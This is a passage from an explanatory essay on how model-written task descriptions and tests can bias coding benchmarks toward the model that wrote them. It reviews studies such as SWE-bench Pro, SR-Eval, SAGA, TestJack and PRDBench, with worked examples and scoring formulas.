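The maintainer's fix comes with four tests. Both 5400 and 5400.0 must give "1h 30m", 3600 must give "1h", and −60 must raise `DurationError`. The builder shows model A the report and the fix, but not the tests, and A writes this description:

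> **Bug:** `format_duration` never uses hours.
> **Actual:** `format_duration(5400)` returns "90m".
> **Expected:** It returns "1h 30m". Numbers have no leading zeros ("1h 5m", not "1h 05m"). Negative input raises `DurationError`.

Model A tends to lay out bug reports the way it laid out the rewritten description, so it may pick out the requirements more reliably from that version than from the user's chatty paragraph. A clear layout helps other models too, but any extra benefit from familiar phrasing goes mainly to A and models in its family.

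**Leaked details.** The rewrite includes the name `DurationError`, which appears in the fix but not in the original report, so no model has to guess it. A model that memorised the fix during training could leak the name even without being shown the code.

The rewrite omits the remark about 5400.0, which seemed unimportant because A always converts such numbers to integers. An agent that doesn't convert them may print "1.0h 30.0m" and fail. The omission therefore hurts any model that would have acted on the remark, but not A.

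**Reinterpretation.** The user wrote "skip the zeros" to make 3600 print as "1h" instead of "1h 0m", but A took the phrase to mean leading zeros. The fix prints "1h 5m", which fits both readings, so A couldn't detect its mistake from that output. An agent that follows A's rewrite may well print "1h 0m" and fail. A fails too, but it would have misread the original anyway, while some of its rivals would have understood it.

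When A interprets a request correctly, spelling out that interpretation helps models that would have misinterpreted it. Suppose ten tasks each contain an ambiguous phrase, and A interprets six of them the way the tests require. Model B would have interpreted eight correctly and model C four. Once A has spelled out its interpretations, all three models will tend to solve the same six tasks. B loses two tasks and C gains two, so the rewriting helps A relative to models that interpret requests more accurately and hurts it relative to those that interpret them less accurately.

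### Details taken from the solution

SWE-bench Pro provides a measurement of how much added detail matters, although people wrote its task descriptions. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the descriptions include a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue, a list of human-written requirements and, where needed, an interface that names new functions and classes. Scale Labs, part of the company that built the benchmark, also credits human experts with this work. An individual writer may have used a chatbot, but by these accounts no model had the job of rewriting the descriptions.

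The writers based the requirements on the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, a requirement states that message. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements name the new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and give the web address pattern that the code must use.

Deng and colleagues tested two models with and without the requirements and interface.

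| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost roughly two-thirds of their score. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that expect particular names and behaviour and so reject correct solutions. This explanation seems to conflict with their statement that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone.

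The extra details raised GPT-5's score by 17.5 points and Opus 4.1's by 14.5. The 3-point difference could be chance, so these results are consistent with leaked details helping most models by a similar amount. Two models are too few to tell whether weaker models gain more or less.

Requirements can also give away more than the tests demand. Deng and colleagues say their requirements describe behaviour without prescribing an implementation. But Raykar's *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* reproduces a task about confirming email addresses. The task's requirements specify which command to call for one database and which two tables to join in another, so an agent has less left to design.

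*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, calls this "requirements inflation". Its author checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that many requirements included implementation details that the tests never check. This is one person's audit and relies on a model's analysis, but Raykar's example shows the same problem.

Human rewriting doesn't guarantee a clear description either. OpenAI still found underspecified and misleading prompts when it audited the benchmark.

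### Details left out or made unclear

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) tested how much omission and ambiguity in task descriptions can hurt performance. They took two older sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and had GPT-4 write three flawed versions of each description: one that left out something essential, one with more than one possible meaning, and one that contradicted itself. They then had seven models, including GPT-4, attempt the problems from both the original and flawed descriptions, using the original tests to check their code.

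One original task description asked for a function to find the volume of a triangular prism. Given a version without the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that required the area of the base as an input.

Five researchers reviewed the new descriptions. They judged 85% to be natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw, and the team corrected the rest by hand.

GPT-4 did badly on the descriptions it had written. The averages for the other six models below come from the published scores.

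| Damaged version | GPT-4's drop | Average drop for the other six models |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, incomplete | 28.7 points | 21.1 points |
| HumanEval, ambiguous | 39.0 points | 25.3 points |
| HumanEval, contradictory | 67.1 points | 60.1 points |
| MBPP, incomplete | 28.2 points | 16.1 points |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0 points | 15.4 points |
| MBPP, contradictory | 30.2 points | 24.3 points |

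GPT-4 lost more points than any other model on the incomplete and ambiguous versions of both sets. If familiar wording were a large advantage, GPT-4 should have lost fewer.

But this test doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. GPT-4 was told to remove or blur details a solver needs, and it may have been best at finding the ones GPT-4 itself needs. Larbi and colleagues also point out that new wording can remove the advantage of having memorised the originals, and GPT-4 may have had more of that advantage to lose. They didn't have a second model damage the same descriptions, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

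The experiment is more useful for showing how much missing information lowers scores. The seven models scored between 12 and 29 points lower on the incomplete versions. A model trying to write a good description would leave out much less, and it could more often fill in the missing details itself.

Larbi and colleagues also asked the models to identify the type of flaw in each damaged description. GPT-4 did best, with a correlation of 0.55 on HumanEval and 0.45 on MBPP, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.50 and 0.42, so writing the flaws gave GPT-4 at most a small advantage in recognising them.

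### Looking for an advantage to the rewriter

The style experiment by Yuan and colleagues came closer to isolating familiar wording, and models gained very little from rewording exam questions.

That result probably understates how much a rewrite can affect a coding task. The rewording was meant to preserve each question's meaning, so the experiment didn't measure the effects of leaks, omissions or reinterpretation. A GitHub issue also tends to be longer and looser than an exam question, which gives the rewriter more to change.

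Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Eval*, describe a coding benchmark whose instructions come from one of the evaluated models. SR-Eval takes existing programming tasks and breaks each into two to five instructions, to imitate a developer who adds requirements one at a time. Qwen3-235B-Instruct did this in several roles:

1. It turned function signatures and documentation from the repository tasks into plain instructions.
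2. It split each task into a core request and several additions.
3. It judged whether the pieces were testable, complete, distinct and realistic, and sent poor ones back for revision.
4. It worked out which pieces depended on others and put them in order.

Claude Sonnet 4, which isn't on the scoreboard, wrote the reference code and tests. The next table shows how Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked among the eleven entries when each model had to build on its own earlier code. Accuracy is the average success rate across the steps, and a task counts as completed only if the model got every step right.

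| Tasks | Accuracy | Rank | Tasks completed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 53.2% | 1st | 16.2% | Joint 6th |
| Java functions | 51.6% | 6th | 15.7% | 9th |
| Python code in repositories | 33.2% | 5th | 4.5% | Joint 3rd |
| Java code in repositories | 23.4% | 1st | 20.0% | Joint 1st |

The model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, had the highest accuracy on two of the four sets, one of which has only 40 tasks. On the other, a set of Python functions, its lead depends on how Zhan and colleagues average the steps. They give the fifth step the same weight as the first, although the published figures imply that only 34 of the 142 tasks have a fifth step. If every instruction counts equally, the related model Qwen3-Coder leads with 300 of 560 solved, against 299 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

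These results don't show a clear advantage for the model that wrote the instructions, but they don't rule one out. Another step in building the benchmark may have lowered Qwen's scores. To remove memorised tasks from the Python repository set, Zhan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b to write each function without seeing the rest of the repository, then dropped the 24 tasks that at least one model solved.

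This is a failure filter, and all three models used in it also appear on the scoreboard. GPT-5 mini, which was not used in the filtering, scored highest on that set, with 39.5%. The filter may have lowered the Qwen family's scores on tasks where familiar instructions raised them, and the published results can't separate the two effects.

Three developers also reviewed 80 of the SR-Eval tasks and rated the instructions 4.7 out of 5 on average for completeness. This is good evidence that the instructions together cover the original task, but it can't show whether the phrasing is easier for a Qwen model to follow than for its rivals.

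Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) provide a better control in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*. They studied 4,782 sessions of software engineers using a coding agent in JetBrains tools, and found that a third had at least three user messages. To make SWE-bench Pro more like those sessions, they had a language model split the descriptions of 700 tasks into three messages each. The resulting benchmark, SWE-TaskFlow, keeps the original code and tests.

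The splitter had to preserve every requirement, add none, and copy technical details such as function names exactly. These rules guard against omission and leaks, although the completeness check was itself done by a model. Slinko and colleagues compared three versions of each task:

| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Single | The original description in one message |
| Concat | The three rewritten parts in one message |
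| Split | The three rewritten parts in separate messages |

The difference between Single and Concat measures the effect of rewriting, and the difference between Concat and Split measures the effect of receiving the parts one at a time. Without Concat, it would be unclear whether a model that did badly on Split had struggled with the conversation or with a requirement that the splitter had garbled.

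Splitting roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but had no consistent effect on solve rates across four models. Most changes were about as large as the variation between runs. The split version includes the rewritten text, so rewriting is unlikely to have had a large effect unless the conversation format cancelled it.

However, that is weak evidence on whether one model family has an advantage. Slinko and colleagues describe the splitter only as a language model, and they ran Concat once on each of three models, all from OpenAI. To test whether models benefit from familiar wording, a study would need splitters from at least two developers and would have to evaluate models from each.

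SWE-TaskFlow also adds questions about how the existing code works, which may allow a comparison between a model's scores on its own questions and on another model's. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 114 questions for one experiment, and a related model, Sol, wrote the 454 used in another. Terra answered about 96% of its own questions correctly, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4 Mini. On Sol's questions, Terra scored 83.0% and Mini scored 69.8%.

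Terra leads by about 13 points on both sets of questions, but in log-odds its lead is about twice as large on its own questions. Terra may have a real advantage on those questions, or the difference may be due to chance, since it got only about five of them wrong. The two sets also cover different tasks, and Sol belongs to the same family as Terra, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage is real.

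### Keeping the developers' own words

In Harvest, Jha and colleagues give agents the requests exactly as Meta's developers typed them, so no model can add a detail from the solution, drop an inconvenient remark or resolve an ambiguity in the task description.

Keeping the user's own words leaves the requests vague. In the example, those words include 5400.0 but not the name of the error, so the agent has to guess it. A builder who keeps them must therefore either use tests that accept any reasonable error or drop the task.

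Verbatim requests can also reflect the assistant the developers were using, because people learn what a tool handles well and change how they write to it. If an assistant always converts decimal numbers correctly, its regular users may stop mentioning them. Their requests then leave out details that this assistant doesn't need but another might, much as A's rewrite did.

Slinko and colleagues found signs that users' requests differ between data sources. They compared the JetBrains sessions with three public collections of conversations with coding assistants, looking only at those with at least three user messages. In one collection, most messages were short instructions to run something. In another, requests to run things and to plan were the most common. In the JetBrains sessions, users most often asked for bug fixes and new features.

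Different users and kinds of work could explain these differences even if no one had adapted to the assistant. But Slinko and colleagues also warn that the mix of requests shifts as products and models change, and they recommend recording when a sample was collected. For a benchmark like Harvest, the assistant's name and version also matter, because they show which models the developers' habits might favour.

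## What goes wrong when a model writes the tests?

A benchmark's tests determine which solutions count as correct. If a model misreads a request in the same way when it writes the tests and when it attempts the task, its wrong solution passes. The tests may also omit cases that the model tends to overlook, or reject correct code that differs from what the model usually writes. Experiments show that model-written tests miss many faults, and miss more when the model is shown the faulty code.

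Nobody seems to have measured how much a model gains over other models on a coding benchmark by writing the tests. Yuan and colleagues' result on wrong answer keys suggests this gain could be larger than the gain from rewording descriptions.

### Three kinds of bad test

Suppose users of the duration library want `parse_duration` to accept inputs such as "1h 30", in capitals or lower case and with any number of spaces, and to raise an error on text it can't read. Model A writes the tests. It might assert the wrong behaviour:

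```python
assert parse_duration("1h 30") == 3630
```

A has again read "1h 30" as one hour and thirty seconds, but the users meant one hour and thirty minutes, or 5,400 seconds. This line therefore passes solutions that make the same mistake and fails the correct ones.

A might also leave out a case that it overlooks in its own code:

```python
# The tests A writes
assert parse_duration("1h 30m") == 5400
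assert parse_duration("1H 30M") == 5400

# A line from the solution A later submits
parts = text.split(" ")
```

In Python, `split(" ")` produces an empty part when the input has two spaces in a row, and the rest of Model A's function crashes on it. The tests never include two spaces in a row, so A passes. Model B's function handles extra spaces but not capitals, which the tests do include, so B fails even though its solution also has just one bug.

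Finally, A might demand its own names or habits:

```python
from durations import split_units
assert split_units("1h 30m") == [(1, "h"), (30, "m")]

with pytest.raises(ValueError):
    parse_duration("1h 30x")
```

The request doesn't mention `split_units`, so a correct solution that does everything inside `parse_duration` fails at the first line. A could fail there too if it picks another name next time. The users would have accepted any clear error, but the `ValueError` check is more likely to favour A, because a model that tests for this error will probably raise it in its own code.

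People write bad tests too, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro found. But when model A writes the tests, they may reflect the same habits as its solutions, whereas a human maintainer's habits have no particular reason to match those of any one model on the leaderboard.

### What the errors do to a score

Suppose A and B each truly solve 60% of the tasks in a benchmark, and A wrote the tests.

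| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that the tests accept | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong solutions that the tests accept | 50% | 20% |
| Tasks solved and accepted | 58.8% | 54.0% |
| Tasks not solved but accepted | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| Measured score | 78.8% | 62.0% |

Two equally good models end up 16.8 points apart. False passes account for 12 points of the gap and false rejections for the other 4.8. B would have to actually solve 84% of the tasks to tie with A on these tests.

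In general, let s be the share of tasks a model truly solves, r the share of its correct solutions that the tests reject, and f the share of its wrong solutions that they accept:

measured score = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × f

Bad tests don't favour any model if r and f are the same for all of them. With r at 6% and f at 35%, the averages for A and B, both models would score 70.4%. But such tests still shrink real differences. A model that truly solves 10 percentage points more of the tasks than another would lead by only 5.9 points.

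False rejections account for more of the gap as models improve, because strong models produce fewer wrong solutions for the tests to accept. If A and B each truly solved 90% of the tasks and the error rates stayed the same, A would lead by 10.2 points, 7.2 of them due to false rejections.

### Catching human mistakes and catching a rival's

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, studied how many wrong solutions model-written tests let through. They collected 1,840 problems from three programming-contest sites, along with wrong human submissions averaging about 37 per problem. They defined a test suite's detection rate as the share of wrong solutions that fail at least one test. Their stricter measure, verifier accuracy, is the share of problems on which the suite catches every known wrong solution.

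Three open models, one from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family, first wrote 50 complete tests per problem. Many of the tests were invalid. The valid tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions, and they caught every wrong solution on fewer than 10% of the problems.

Builders can avoid wrong expected values by generating only the inputs and running a trusted solution to get the outputs. LiveCodeBench does this with large numbers of random inputs. The missing cases remain, however, because random inputs tend to catch the same bugs again and again. Ma and colleagues approximate the limit this way:

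detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^m, where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When tests are correlated, a suite is equivalent to a smaller number of independent tests. If a test has on average a 10% chance of exposing a bug and the correlation between tests is 0.05, a suite of 50 is equivalent to about 14 independent tests and catches the bug 78% of the time. Even an unlimited number of tests would be equivalent to only 20 independent ones and would catch it 88% of the time.

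Their own method, SAGA, has the model study ten correct human solutions to each problem to see which limits and special cases they handle. The model also compares wrong submissions with the same users' later corrections. It then writes scripts that generate test inputs, and a trusted solution supplies the expected outputs. The next table compares SAGA with earlier methods on 270 recent problems, using 50 tests per problem and DeepSeek-V3 as the test writer.

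| Method | Wrong solutions caught | Problems with every wrong solution caught |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain (the model writes inputs and outputs) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus (varies existing inputs) | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

A version of SAGA that used only correct solutions still caught 88.0% of wrong solutions, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having people's wrong solutions. The rate also varied with the model that wrote the tests, from 79.8% with a small Qwen coding model to 90.5% with a larger one. Even with the best results in the table, at least one known wrong solution passed the tests on two-thirds of the problems.

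Better tests can also change a ranking. Ma and colleagues scored models on 101 problems with LiveCodeBench's tests and then with SAGA's. The average score fell by about a tenth, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B swapped places. The problems were the same, so the tests caused the swap, although a small difference between two models can also reverse by chance.

In the study, test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed far more of the human errors than of the model errors. When Ma and colleagues mapped the errors by similarity, the models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were widely scattered.

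This doesn't show that a test writer favours itself over other models. Suppose A's tests catch 90% of every model's wrong solutions and 60% of people's. The tests are weaker on human mistakes, but they are fair to the leaderboard's entrants, which are all models. Another suite might catch human and model mistakes equally often on average but still favour A, because it misses half of A's mistakes and few of B's. If models' errors do cluster tightly, A's tests may treat most models alike, and all of them would benefit from the mistakes those tests miss.

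One result from Ma and colleagues comes closer to favouritism. On older AtCoder problems, whose official tests are public, models' solutions did much better on tests the models had written themselves than on the official ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to blind spots, but tests that were too easy would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run each model's solutions on every other model's tests and use trusted tests to establish which solutions are correct.

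### Tests written after the code

A model that has written faulty code may go on to write tests that confirm it. If its `format_duration` prints "1h 0m" for 3,600 seconds when the description asks for "1h", a test based on the code will expect "1h 0m". Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this weakens the tests:

1. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each wrote ten solutions to every task in three sets of Python problems.
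2. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong outputs. They dropped any that failed more than half of the problem's own tests, because those faults were too easy to catch.
3. For each task, they kept the wrong solution that failed the fewest tests.
4. The models wrote tests for these tasks, sometimes with the faulty code in view and sometimes with only the description.

A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code, as a user of a coding assistant might request, detected about 14%. To make the comparison fair, the researchers inserted the stored faulty code into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply.

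They also tried prompts that might have made the models more careful. The next table shows how far detection fell below the rate for the description alone, averaged over the five models.

| What the test writer works from | Drop in faults detected |
|---|---|
| Description and faulty code | 13.2 points |
| Faulty code only | 15.1 points |
| Its own summary of the code | 15.5 points |
| The code, after reasoning step by step | 14.4 points |
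| The code, followed by questions to check its own tests | 13.4 points |
| The conversation in which it wrote the code | 12.7 points |

The step-by-step and conversation figures are averages of the published results for each model. The paper's summary gives 13.4 and 11.7, but with either set of figures, none of the prompts recovered the loss. Once the models could see the code, removing the description lowered scores by only another 1.9 points, which suggests that the models were relying mainly on the code.

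Writing more tests didn't help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults. Both sets ran about 97% of the lines of code.

The problem seems to be the tests' expected values. Tests written from the description often used fewer of the inputs that make faulty and correct code behave differently, yet they detected more faults. When models had seen the code, their tests often used such inputs but paired them with the wrong expected output. Some of those outputs were probably copied from what the faulty code returned. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't count the copies or check the assertions directly, so the fall from 25% to 14% doesn't measure how often faults passed from code to tests.

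Even without seeing the code, the models missed three-quarters of the faults. These faults were deliberately hard, so the models should miss a smaller share of ordinary ones. The experiment didn't compare how often a model caught its own faults with how often it caught another model's, so it can't show whether a different model would have been a better tester.

The risk for benchmarks is greatest when one model writes both the reference solution and the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for SR-Eval. The tests could then repeat a fault in the reference solution, and the benchmark would reject agents that correctly followed the task description.

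### Agreement in place of a reference solution

*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) uses the phrase "circularity of error" for test generation that treats the code under test as correct. Such tests record what the code does, whether or not that is what it should do.

One paper looks for a way to produce reliable tests when no trusted solution exists. Models write such tests poorly without help. Depending on the method, only 35% to 51% of the tests a Gemma model wrote for BigCodeBench were valid. For a Qwen coding model on the Less Basic Python Problems set, the figure was 54% to 73%.

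Their system, ConVerTest, uses agreement as a substitute for a trusted solution. The model outlines a test without the expected result, completes it several times, and keeps the most common version. It also writes several solutions and revises each one after questioning its own work. The system then runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. Each group gets a score:

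score = number of tests passed × √(number of solutions in the group)

The system treats a solution from the top group as the standard and discards any test that this solution fails. Taherkhani and colleagues report that the whole procedure raised the share of valid tests by up to 39% over simpler methods.

Selecting solutions by agreement removes a model's occasional mistakes but can preserve its consistent ones. Suppose a model writes 20 solutions, and 16 of them treat "1h 30" as one hour and thirty seconds. Each group of solutions is scored by multiplying the number of tests it passes by the square root of its size. The 16 pass 12 tests and score 12 × 4 = 48. The other four read the text correctly and pass 15 tests, but score only 15 × 2 = 30. The system therefore selects the misreading and throws out the tests that contradict it.

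Fewer random mistakes in the tests clearly help someone testing a program, but a benchmark builder has to worry more about consistent mistakes, because the model will probably repeat them when it is tested.

### What running tests on a reference solution proves

Most benchmark builders have a reference solution, and they keep a new test only if that solution passes it. This proves that at least one program can pass the test. If the test also fails on the original code, its result depends on something the solution changed.

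Whether the test is fair to other solutions is a separate question. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe the ideal case as a set of nested behaviours:

behaviour the tests check ⊆ behaviour the description requires ⊆ behaviour of the reference solution

The reference solution meets every requirement in the description, but it also contains details that the description leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. A test for one of those details passes on the reference solution and rejects correct programs that differ on it. The next table shows the result of the check on four tests for the duration library.

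| Test | Result on the maintainer's fix | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Expects 3,630 for "1h 30" | Fails | The builder removes a wrong test |
| Tries only single spaces | Passes | The missing case stays missing |
| Requires the exact message "bad duration" | Passes if the fix uses those words | Correct solutions with other messages fail |
| Expects the right answer for an input that the fix gets wrong | Fails | The builder removes a good test |

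The check therefore works well for catching tests that expect the wrong result, provided the reference solution is right. It doesn't detect missing cases, and it passes tests that require particular names or structure if the reference solution uses the same ones. If A also wrote the reference solution, even the first test could pass, because the test and the solution would both contain A's misreading.

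### PRDBench

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, describe PRDBench, which asks agents to build 50 complete Python projects from written requirements. Models did much of the construction:

1. Code agents "such as Claude Code" wrote the requirements, and GPT-4.1 wrote an outline of the tests.
2. Code agents wrote a rough version of each project and turned the outline into detailed tests that fit it.
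3. People ran the tests and checked the expected results against the requirements.
4. The agents fixed whatever people reported. Only tasks that went through at least five rounds of this stayed in the benchmark.
5. The builders removed the rough version, so that the evaluated agents had to start from nothing.

The finished benchmark has 1,258 checks. Most run a command and compare its output with the expected output, and others are ordinary unit tests or file comparisons. People needed about eight hours per project.

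Their review should have caught many wrong expectations. It was less suited to finding missing cases, because reviewers judged the tests they were given, using requirements an agent had written. The design also builds in the third kind of bad test to some extent, because in the main setting each submission has to work with file names, commands and interfaces from the building agents' version of the project.

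The scoreboard also included models from the same families as the builders. Fu and colleagues don't say which version of Claude wrote the tests, so it isn't clear whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the builders. The table shows the top four entries in the first round and two others. Agents got a second attempt after feedback on their failures.

| Agent | First attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
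| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with basic tools | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with basic tools | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 62.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder with basic tools | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with basic tools | 22.8% | 27.3% |

All four leaders run on Claude or GPT models, which are strong at coding and might have led on anyone's tests. Gemini 3 Pro's low score is more surprising, since its successor nearly tied for first place on Harvest. The basic agent software or a poor fit with the required interfaces could explain it.

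Fu and colleagues tried a version in which agents could design their own interfaces and a model adapted the tests to each submission. The rankings stayed about the same, which is some evidence against a large advantage from familiar interfaces. But the gaps between agents narrowed, and the researchers couldn't separate faults in the agents' programs from mistakes in adapting the tests. They consider the fixed interfaces more reliable for now.

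A fine-tuned Qwen model runs the checks and judges whether each result is acceptable. It agreed with human scores about 92% of the time. Qwen models are also among the models being ranked, so the judge's scores could be biased, in addition to any effect from the tests.

### Tests that respond to each submission

TestJack, a system built by Yao and colleagues, starts with submissions that have passed a benchmark's tests and looks for faults those tests missed. An agent running GPT-5.5 lists the requirements in the task description, inspects the submitted code, and writes a test for each suspected violation. The reference solution must pass the test, and the submission must fail it. A second agent then checks whether the description requires the behaviour being tested, without relying on the reference solution.

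The agents examined 4,487 passing submissions on five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 (34.4%), which lowered the overall solve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One rejected program was supposed to produce a smaller compressed file. It cut off the end of the file, which made the file unreadable, but it passed because the official tests compared only the lengths.

On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5.5 wrote extra tests before seeing the submissions, using the description, the existing tests and the reference solution. Those tests caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit rejected. A capable model can therefore miss many cases when it writes tests in advance, yet find them when it has a particular program to examine.

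This is compatible with the finding that faulty code makes a model's tests worse. The models in that experiment tended to treat the code as a guide to what was right, and they had no trusted solution to check their tests against. TestJack, by contrast, tells its agent to distrust the submission and discards any test that the reference solution fails.

GPT-5.5 wrote the tests used to audit submissions from GPT-5.6, three versions of Claude Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 itself. If it overlooks the same cases when writing tests as when writing solutions, the audit will miss more of its wrong solutions than of other models'. Suppose GPT-5.5 and Claude each have 100 passing submissions, of which 40 are wrong. If the audit finds 24 of GPT-5.5's wrong submissions and 36 of Claude's, GPT-5.5 is left with 76 passes and Claude with 64, even though each has 60 correct submissions.

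Neither the overall rejection rate nor a comparison between benchmarks can show whether anything like this happened. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written tests for original tasks. The SWE-bench rate could be lower because all the submissions came from GPT-5.6, a model related to the auditor, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and tests. A second audit by a model from another developer would be more informative.

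TestJack's rule for unstated requirements also depends on the evaluated models. If the description only implies a requirement and more than half of the models usually ignore it, TestJack attributes the failure to the description and doesn't reject solutions for it. This protects agents from tests based on details that nobody could guess, but it also excuses an oversight that most models share, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

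The rule counts each model separately, so families with more models have more influence. When all six models have passing submissions, the rule excuses ignoring a requirement if the three Claude models and one GPT model all do so, but counts it against Gemini if only Gemini does.

Yao and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that audits a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the full audit's rejections at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit agreed with only about half of its 1,863 rejections. Yao and colleagues blame unclear descriptions for most of the disagreement. The choice of submissions could also introduce a bias, because a model with more entries in the pool is more likely to have tests aimed at its mistakes.

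Both versions of the audit examine only passing submissions, so they can correct false passes but not false rejections. If the original tests rejected many of B's correct solutions, B's score stays too low no matter how good the audit is.

### A missing test for a security flaw

In a smaller case, a programmer asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of git, the tool developers use to track changes to code, and had Codex write the tests. The program passed, but when the programmer read the code, they found two parts that broke explicit instructions, both of which the tests had missed. The program also let users commit and modify files outside the project's folder, which is a security risk.

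The model that wrote the tests and the model being tested both came from OpenAI. After improving the tests, the programmer ran GPT-5.2-Codex a few times, and it left the same security hole in 75% of the runs. This is consistent with OpenAI's models sharing a blind spot, but the programmer didn't try other developers' models, either to write the tests or to take them, and those might have missed the hole too.

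Adding tests for the two broken instructions was easy. The programmer thought a test for the security flaw would be too strict, because the instructions never mentioned files outside the folder. Mentioning them would make the test fair, but would also warn every agent about a danger that a good developer should notice without being told.

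## Which design choices reduce the bias, and what do they cost?

The most direct safeguard is to build the benchmark with models from families that don't appear on its leaderboard. Where that is impractical, the work can be split among several models. This removed most of the self-bias in experiments with exam questions, though nobody seems to have tested it on coding tasks. Neither step fixes a skewed filter or a bad test, so benchmark developers also need to correct for the tasks they dropped and check the ones they kept.

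### Builders from outside the leaderboard

If model A writes the task descriptions and tests, and the leaderboard excludes every model in A's family, A's tendencies can't raise its own score or a related model's. The exclusion prevents this bias whether it comes from task selection, wording or tests.

*AUTODATABENCH* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates some of the roles. The benchmark scores agents on how well they write training tasks. Each agent receives an existing task and six transcripts of a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempting it, then writes a new task meant to provoke the same kinds of behaviour. Claude Opus 5 lists those behaviours beforehand and later judges whether the new task provoked them. Claude can't favour a model from its own family, because neither the target nor any of the five scored agents is a Claude model.

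The separation isn't complete, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is both the target and one of the scored agents. A task has the right difficulty if the target solves it in one to four of six attempts. DeepSeek had the highest share of tasks at the right difficulty, 25%. Luo and colleagues think this is because it mostly stayed close to the original tasks, rather than because it predicts its own abilities well. Only 5 of its 12 tasks at the right difficulty passed the checks for copying and other defects, and it finished last. Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the judging with another model, so they didn't measure the benefit of using Claude.

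Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that outside builders agree with one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a Bemba translation benchmark and marked three open models on it. All three builders ranked Gemma3-27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third, although GPT-4.1 rated Qwen lower than the others did. When the builders ranked one another, each put itself first. Xu and colleagues expect outside builders to be reliable when they are much stronger than the models they test.

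That condition is hard to meet for frontier models, because the best builders are also the models that readers want to compare. Benchmark teams must either leave a leading developer off the leaderboard or use a weaker builder. The choice of builder also affects cost and time. In AutoDataBench, one usable task cost $4.81 and took 410 minutes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with $27.69 and 202 minutes with GPT-5.6-Sol.

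### Models from different companies share mistakes

Using a model from another developer doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a link. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

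Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, looked for shared mistakes in code. Five coding tools, running a total of 23 models, wrote versions of a missile-launch decision program from a specification that researchers had given to human programmers in the 1980s. The 48 programs that passed a screening test then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

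Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool. Many failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The faulty programs instead computed the circle passing through all three points, which can be much larger. If a model that made the same mistake wrote the tests, wrong programs from several companies would pass. The experiment used only one specification, so the percentages may not hold for others.

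Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with twelve models and 224 contest-style problems. If two solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, chance alone predicts this many shared failures:

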